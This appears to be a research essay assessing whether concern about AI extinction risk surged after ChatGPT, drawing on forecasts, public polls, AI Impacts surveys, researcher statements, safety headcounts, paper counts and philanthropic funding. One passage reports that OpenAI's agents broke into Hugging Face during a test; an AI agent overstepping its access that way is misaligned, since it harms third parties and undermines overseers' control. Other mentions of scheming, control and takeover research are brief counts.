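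In *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, Charles (2021) asked forecasters to predict the amount for 2025. Soon after the question opened, ten forecasters gave a median of $64 million, almost exactly what the foundation gave in 2021, and a 10% chance of more than $220 million. For 2030, a smaller group gave a median of $39 million and a 23% chance of less than $10 million. They expected animal welfare to grow most among the foundation's causes. Charles thought the AI medians looked low.

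The predictions were much too low. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These categories may not match the question's, but more than a third of the 2025 money would have to be excluded to bring the total under $220 million.

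Forecasters were still predicting $75.5 million when the question closed in May 2025, less than half of what the foundation had committed the year before. Either they were counting something narrower or the few people who had answered were no longer paying attention.

The rise in grants is good evidence for D, since people close to the field gave it less than a 10% chance. But it is poor evidence for the surge view as a whole. That view predicts that mainstream institutions will take up the subject unprompted, and the foundation had been funding this work since long before ChatGPT.

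Forecasts of the number of research papers erred the other way: they were too high. Eighty-four people answered the Metaculus question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* for the six months from December 2020. They expected 287 papers, and the count was 260. For the year from January 2021, the median forecast was 583 and the count was 560. For the two years from February 2021, forecasters expected 1,464 and the count was 1,211. Subtracting 560 from 1,211 suggests about 650 papers in the second year, roughly 16% more than in the first.

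That two-year period ended eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it covers the trend before any surge. Two longer versions of the question remain unresolved on Metaculus. The forecast for 2021 through 2026 stood at 7,121 when it closed in February 2025, which requires growth of about 30% a year from the 2021 figure. The forecast for the ten years to February 2031 was about 14,500, which requires about 20% a year. Both forecasts were made after ChatGPT's release, so neither is an early prediction. All these counts also include explainability, much of which has little to do with severe harm.

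Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated the number of papers in various branches of the field. One reading is that AI improved faster than people expected while attention to it lagged behind. Prieto was cautious about this, because six-month counts of papers may follow conference deadlines, and most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT or very soon after it. A forecasting contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021 had a similar result. After a year, AI had fallen short of the forecasts on only one benchmark, which tested robustness, meaning how well a system copes with inputs chosen to fool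 it.

In 2020, Shah forecast when at least half of the leading AI researchers whose work was relevant to AGI would both understand the main safety concerns and think that nobody should build superintelligent AI before solving them. He imagined measuring this by interviewing 2,000 researchers every year, the thousand best paid in industry and the thousand most cited in universities. He expected a warning shot or an excellent paper to make the concerns prominent, and the rest of the field to follow within one to ten years. He first estimated a 35% chance that a majority would agree within 20 years and a 35% chance that this would happen after 2100 or never. After reading other people's arguments, he raised the chance of "after 2100 or never" to 40%, and the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%.

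The interviews were imaginary, so nobody can resolve this forecast exactly, but it shows that Shah's optimism in 2019 depended little on a consensus. A year after giving his 90% estimate, he gave a 40% chance that most leading researchers would not accept the safety concerns this century.

In November 2020, LessWrong readers put numbers on something close to G. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI if everyone working on alignment carried on, and the chance if they all stopped that day. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 53% and 93%. Another reader calculated that these figures gave the existing community about a 43% chance of solving the problem if nobody else did, and left only a 7% chance of escaping catastrophe for any other reason. The reader found this hard to believe, because people who build AI systems always put some effort into making them do what users want, or the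 products would be useless. Kokotajlo said he had answered quickly and might have been too hopeful about the community, but he stood by the 7%. Like Shah's 90%, his answer assumed that past work remained, so it is only indirect evidence about G.

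## Agreement about the danger after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI's power plain to the public (claim A) within months. In March 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults had heard of it, although only 14% had tried it. Pew also found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, but rose to 52% by August 2023. It stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT may not be the only cause of the rise, because OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and famous scientists began warning that spring that AI could cause human extinction.

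In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A year later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk of hacking (73%), job losses (65%) and greater inequality (54%). The lower figure for extinction in the second poll doesn't show that fear faded, because someone can think extinction somewhat likely without calling the risk high.

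People outside the United States are also concerned. In November 2026, 59% of 1,800 Russian adults said fears of losing control of AI were justified, and 31% called them exaggerated, according to KP.ru's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. Older people were more worried than younger ones.

It is harder to say how much voters care. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But few thought either party would handle AI better, and data centres were the AI issue that stood out in the midterm campaigns. These polls asked about AI on its own, so they cannot show whether anybody would put it ahead of prices or health care when voting.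 SmarterArticles noted that 85% of chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and asked why people who expect machines to destroy them carry on as before.

### Scientists who changed their minds

In the spring of 2023, it became respectable for leading scientists to say they feared catastrophe (claim B). In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton,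 whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists company leaders among the signatories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Daniela Amodei and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim.

None of them lost standing over it. Hinton won a Nobel Prize the following year, and Bengio later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned.

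Hinton and Bengio have both explained why they changed their minds. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains do, because many copies of one model can pool what each has learned. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a talk in which Bengio said that researchers had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, and that it might now take only a few years. He has also written that he had come across the arguments for danger years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough.

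Both accounts fit Christiano's and Shah's prediction that researchers would worry more once they had better evidence. Bengio's also resembles Holly Elmore's, since he understood ChatGPT's significance through arguments he already knew. Neither man says he had been waiting until it was acceptable to be afraid. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2017, when he wrote that more respected scientists might come on board.

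### From the first letters to September 2026

Concern did not rise steadily after 2023. According to insider.gr's Greek summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, the people who expected catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and costs. In 2023, a forum commenter had feared that the public would come to dismiss AI risk as a stale problem from that year.

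Campaigners kept pushing for restrictions on AI. Yudkowsky turned to the general public, first with a 2023 article in Time that proposed enforcing international limits on computing power with air strikes if necessary. He followed it with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book written with Nate Soares. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. More than 50,000 people signed the call, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

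In 2026 the warnings came increasingly from inside the companies. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly. By the summer he was complaining about how slowly governments react. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

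On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

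The 2023 pause letter had asked for much more and got far less support from the people who would have had to comply. The 2026 signatories could agree partly because they were asking others to prepare for a slowdown that might never be needed. Their statement is therefore good evidence that worry about the danger had become respectable inside the companies, but weak evidence that the signatories would give anything up.

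Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows one of his posts with 24 million views. Other researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk, collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who by then led alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated or slowed AI. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

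This is close to the process Grace had described, in which one person risks embarrassment and makes it easier for the next to speak. Coxon's posts suggest that there had been pluralistic ignorance inside the companies. He wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press, while "I hear the same people express fear privately". If so, the 2023 statement had made it acceptable to call the risk of extinction a priority in general terms, but many insiders still did not feel free to say how likely they thought extinction was. His account is one person's impression of private conversations, though Hubinger and others supported its substance under their own names.

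The order of events does not show whether Coxon's example or the AI incidents mattered more. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, and other developers then reported similar incidents. These warning shots happened before most of the September statements. Statements made after both Coxon's example and the incidents are not a clean test of Grace's causal claim.

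Days after the resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development and independent evaluation of the models. Hinton and Bengio also published a paper that month with Clark, Pachocki and others, so executives shared a byline with academics who had been warning about their products.

Paul Christiano went further than he had before, saying he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In June 2022 he had predicted that there would probably be no strong consensus on the danger until AI systems posed a meaningful risk each year. By his own estimate they now did, and there was still no strong consensus, with the American president calling warnings about AI a hoax.

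### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The best evidence on whether experts agree (claim C) comes from a survey that AI Impacts has run four times. Katja Grace, who has led every round, is a participant in this debate, but she set most of the questions before ChatGPT existed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey.

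| Round | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | About half |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 5% for 2016 and 2022 comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. The later figures come from a question about whether future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces this wording. In the 2023 round, 1,321 people answered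 the question, and in the last round, 1,489 answered one of three versions of it.

The median date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the larger shift. The extinction estimate stayed at 5% in 2023 and doubled a year later. Most of the rise in support for more safety research came before ChatGPT, from about half of researchers in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Only 3% more came to support it afterwards, whereas the surge view implies a jump.

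Grace took Yudkowsky to mean that people's uncertainty would stay much the same until AGI. If he did mean that, the survey is evidence against him, because informed estimates of when AGI would arrive moved 17 years closer in the two and a half years from mid-2022.

Researchers' opinions about the danger shifted after ChatGPT but did not converge. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania found that in the December 2024 answers, a quarter of the researchers gave the extinction question 1% or less, and a quarter gave it 25% or more. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, which is to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude. This is a good reply in principle, but the researchers did not agree on policy either. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the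 next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower.

Extinction was not most respondents' main worry. In the same round, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and still name another concern first, but these answers suggest that not many researchers are very worried about that chance.

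AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and only about 10% replied. It invited people who had published in six leading venues, whereas the 2016 round covered two conferences, so some of the change may reflect who was asked. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the events of 2026.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The median date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 round, which Yudkowsky had cited. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, people's median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 5% when they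 answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The 10% figure has nevertheless spread widely. Aaron Scher of MIRI quoted it to Washington State viewers in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question and also got 10%. The paper compares this with the 2023 respondents' median of 5%. It suggests that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls, and the choices developers made in aligning them.

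### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differed by decades in 2026, even among people who study the question full-time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public who answer the same kinds of question over three years. The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, counted AI as AGI only if it did better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, in 2047.

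Forecasters at AI Futures, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, allowed for much earlier dates. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027, and Eli Lifland gave the same chance for 2028. Each also gave a 10% chance that it would come after the middle of the next century. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Amodei had gone further in 2025, predicting systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

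Researchers disagreed in October 2026 about whether AGI already existed. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI had already arrived and 52% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The sample is small, but its range of views matches that of the larger surveys. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that figure is representative, the field has moved towards the position that Shah thought in 2020 would take decades to win a majority. That position was refusing to build superintelligence until it is safe, which is a stronger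 commitment than wanting to slow down.

Opinions were just as divided in Scandinavia. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance at 60–80%, others considered the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

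One study does show wide agreement, but about a lower threshold of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international experts in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so the result does not show that the experts expected anything close to extinction.

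### The complaint about distraction

Yudkowsky had predicted that prominent people would keep dismissing extinction and pointing to respectable problems such as biased loan decisions. Critics began doing this almost as soon as the 2023 letters appeared. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the reaction. A Nature editorial called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, complained that safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of technology companies, called existential risk a ghost story.

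Häggström, a mathematician who sides with the safety researchers, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from people working on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. On the safety side, Hinton called extinction the more serious threat but also said that people urgently needed to confront discrimination.

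Two early studies suggest that critics were wrong to complain that attention to AI safety takes attention away from AI ethics. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023, after that year's letters. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethics. Häggström warned that neither study settles the matter, since much else was going on in 2023, but the critics had offered no comparable evidence for their claim.

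Other objections concern motives or power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Some sceptics there added that rules written with doomsday in mind could favour large companies over small ones. After the September 2026 headlines, *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) attributed the alarm to the technology industry's ideologies. Politicians also began to divide. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. Grace had expected such sides to form, although concern about the speed of AI development still crossed party lines.

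### Yudkowsky's predictions so far

| What Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 | Record to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sign short of AGI will be so clear that everyone knows it and agrees on it | Correct so far. People disputed the meaning of ChatGPT, of the July hacking incident and of every new model |
| No undeniable sign will come ten, five or two years before AGI | Untestable until AGI arrives, but no such sign has appeared |
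| After each breakthrough it will still be hard to guess how many more AGI needs | Correct. Half of one group of researchers think a fundamental breakthrough is missing and a fifth think current methods are enough |
| It will become acceptable to say that AGI is 10 to 15 years away only very near the end, and others will still dispute it | The dispute continues, but the first part looks wrong |
| Heads of major research groups will write against worrying about extinction | Mostly wrong. LeCun did, while leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement |
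| Any panic will start from something like a Hollywood film and be about trivial dangers | Wrong about 2026, if that counts as a panic. It followed a real security breach and a resignation, and extinction was the subject |
| If someone proposes an alarm, the next person will propose another | Correct. Nobody has won wide support for one |

His remaining prediction was that people who put off safety work would keep putting it off. Whether it came true depends on how many people joined the field after 2022.

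The prediction about acceptability has been his least accurate. He had imagined scientists saying such things openly only in the last couple of years or months before AGI. They were doing so by the spring of 2023, which would put AGI at about 2025 if his timing was right. His defenders can say that AGI has come or is about to, and some researchers agree. But even if it came in 2027, respected people would have been able to speak freely for four years, long enough to be of practical use.

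His prediction about research heads was wrong mainly because he expected company leaders to dismiss the danger. Critics of the companies dismissed it instead, using the argument he had predicted.

Researchers had set several conditions for believing AGI was near, including that an AI should seem smart in conversation. Yudkowsky treated any AI that met this condition as AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart to many users, and one reader asked in a comment on his essay whether it must therefore be AGI. Hardly anyone in the field concluded that it was. Researchers moved their estimates for AGI about a dozen years closer and kept disagreeing. Yudkowsky was wrong that this sign would come only at the end, but right that people would explain it away. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as earlier milestones that people had proposed as signs of AGI, and that machines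 then reached without persuading many people that AGI was close.

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might begin the age of AGI. Within days, Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus had signed the pause letter in 2023, so he accepted that AI could be dangerous even though he rejected the claim that AGI was here.

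## People, papers and money since 2022

The number of people working on AI safety has grown every year since ChatGPT's release, but it was already growing every year before then. Claim D is that safety effort rose above its earlier trend, and claim E is that it rose relative to capabilities work. The evidence on both claims differs between people, papers and money.

### How McAleese counts people

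In September 2025 Stephen McAleese repeated his 2022 headcount. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety make one FTE. He calls his figure for each organisation an intuitive guess, based on the same kinds of public information as in 2022. For the second count he used an AI research tool to find organisations and checked their websites himself.

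In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. In 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total.

McAleese also reconstructed the earlier years and fitted curves to them. Technical FTEs grew by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. The 30% is only a rough average, because he found that a straight line fitted the non-technical numbers well, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate. Technical growth was slow until about 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and then sped up. Non-technical growth sped up around 2023.

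To estimate past staff numbers, he assumed that every organisation had always had as many safety staff as in 2025. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are therefore counted from 2010, the year the company started. This makes the early numbers too high and the growth rate too low. The curve also rises only when a new organisation opens, so it misses hiring at existing ones.

Technical groups that started in 2021 had about 110 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, those from 2022 and 2023 had about 140 each, and those from 2024 had about 85. Newer groups have had less time to hire, but these figures show no jump in new organisations after ChatGPT. When one reader said the curve seemed to be starting to level off, McAleese replied that his data for 2025 stopped in September.

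### The forecast made before ChatGPT

McAleese's 2022 model allows a better test of claim D because he published it nine weeks before ChatGPT's release, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (28 September 2022). He corrected the post's tables in the following days and added two small groups in February 2023. The model estimated about 200 technical researchers in 2022 and 1,000 in 2028. In 2025 he reported that it had predicted 484 for that year, which is consistent with the curve he published in 2022. His new count was 604, 25% more.

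That looks like a modest surge, but the model was already too low when he published it. His own count for 2022 was 277, nearly 40% above the model's figure. The gap had narrowed to 25% by 2025, so the field did not pull away from the forecast. Growth from 277 to 604 was about 30% a year, close to the 28% he had estimated for the years before ChatGPT.

The two counts are also not directly comparable, because the second list is longer. The table compares the lists group by group to show where the increase came from. Its figures are approximate and use a version of the 2025 list with 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs.

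| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| **2022:** groups named on the first list | 197 | 76 |
| **2022:** other people, including independent researchers | 80 | 10 |
| **2025:** the same named groups | 240 | 166 |
| **2025:** groups that existed by 2022 but were not named on the first list | 140 | 130 |
| **2025:** groups founded in 2023 or later | 240 | 195 |

The technical total for 2025 would be about 480 without the older groups that he did not name in 2022, almost exactly what the model predicted. This adjustment is crude, because the first count probably included some people from those groups among its 80 others.

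The technical groups on the first list hardly grew. Their apparent growth comes entirely from Apart Research, which McAleese mistakenly listed twice in 2025, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The remaining groups had about 190 FTEs in both years. Company teams grew, while the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI stopped doing technical research.

Non-technical work grew faster. The groups on the first list more than doubled in size, although a reader at one of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs belonged in the count. Nearly 200 more people worked at organisations founded after 2022. About a third of the overall increase comes from counting older organisations that McAleese had left out, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now. Even allowing for that, non-technical work probably rose well above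 its earlier trend.

Several readers thought the 2025 technical count was too low. One said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 30. Another, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, compared with his 10, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. The same reader pointed out that McAleese was counting people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that. McAleese agreed, and added that many company employees might work on safety only some of the time and could together add a lot to the total.

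A third reader noticed that McAleese had also raised his estimates for past years. The new list had more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, up from fewer than 50 in the old one. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who had been working on safety for years, he is probably missing between a third and a half of the field now. McAleese replied that the constant-staffing assumption explained part of the change.

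An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the share of people missed changes over time. That share has probably grown at the companies, which have hired many people who might do some safety work, so technical growth may have been faster than 30% a year.

### What the headcount does to the discount

McAleese's totals can replace some of the invented numbers in the worked example about discounting early work. If the field grew steadily from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, it did about 2,840 person-years of work over those four years. It would have done 1,600 if it had stayed at 400 people, and about 2,410 if it had kept growing at 28% a year. If returns are logarithmic, growth above that 28% trend reduced the value of an early person-year by about 15%, compared with 88% for the surge to 10,000 people in the worked example.

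One of McAleese's readers called the field puny and compared it with the 690,900 full-time green jobs in Britain in 2023. McAleese replied that a few thousand talented people had sometimes been enough to make progress on a major technical problem. The reader agreed this might be true, but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many.

Evidence for 2026 is partial. One estimate from April 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work on safety, but the share is probably lower for less prestigious programmes. Most fellows are junior, and employers have too few senior researchers to supervise them. Interest in the field has therefore risen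 much faster than the number of jobs, which is the bottleneck that early workers feared.

### Papers at the main conferences

Publications grew much faster than staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes, with separate classes for fairness and general reliability.

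| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew by about 75% a year between 2019 and 2022. At that rate there would have been about 260 in 2025, a third of the actual number. The earlier trend is uncertain because it starts from nine papers, but the break from it in 2024 is too large to be noise. The timing also fits, since researchers who changed subject after ChatGPT needed time to do the work and get it accepted. This is strong evidence for claim D among academics, and the rising share supports claim E.

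Most of the new authors come from outside the established field. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the study tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, far too few to explain the change. This is the clearest sign that academics have taken up safety, as proponents of the surge view predicted.

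Nearly three quarters of the 2,328 safety papers deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), alignment training, robustness to hostile inputs, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 34 deal with scheming and deception. Nine are about control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it is hostile, and five are about models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Together, these last three groups make up 2% of the total, though they are the closest to Bostrom's fear of a system that behaves well until it is strong.

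Conference papers give an incomplete picture of the field because safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts. The neglected subjects therefore probably get more attention than these numbers suggest. The study also did not score papers for their relevance to extreme risks. It found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes contradict one another.

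### All AI research

Safety makes up a smaller share of AI research as a whole, and its growth there has been less dramatic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find safety articles in a database of English-language academic publications. ETO first counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, in *The state of global AI safety research*, and then about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, in *Still a drop in the bucket*. Both times, safety made up about 2% of AI research.

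The number of safety articles published each year grew by 315% over the first period and 312% over the second, or about 33% a year in both. ETO found an especially big jump in 2023, but the average growth rate over the whole period did not change.

The 2026 update covers 2019 to 2024. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The corresponding page for all AI research implies about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share had risen to about 3%. Part of that rise may come from a new classification of research fields, described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

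Safety research also grew faster than AI research as a whole in the two largest producers, the United States and China. ETO reports that American safety articles increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all American AI articles. In China, the increases were 365% and 119%. Claim E therefore holds for academic publishing by both measures, although about 97% of AI articles were still not about safety.

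### Philanthropic money

Grants grew later than papers, but then very fast. AI-risk grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, grew by about 38% a year between 2021 and 2024, if the categories match, and much faster in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. ChatGPT may have started this growth, but the foundation attributes its hurry to more recent events, including faster AI progress, the growth of AI companies' revenue and its staff's use of AI.

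The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the charitable grants platform Manifund keeps up to date, gives estimates for each main funder as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
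| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, so giving roughly tripled in a year. These totals count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list. Manifund calls many of the numbers best guesses, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own figure of $351 million. The entry for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Its programme also covers AI's effects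 on young people, which this report does not count as AI safety effort.

Most of this money does not come from newly convinced donors. Coefficient Giving, a longtime funder of the field, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. One of its two main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, gave the other $34 million. A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also concluded that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders were longtime funders of the field, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced people.

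This could change. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that there are too few advisers to vet the projects. It is a recruitment notice for grantmakers and describes hopes, so it is weak evidence of future spending. The staff shortage is plausible, though, since Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint.

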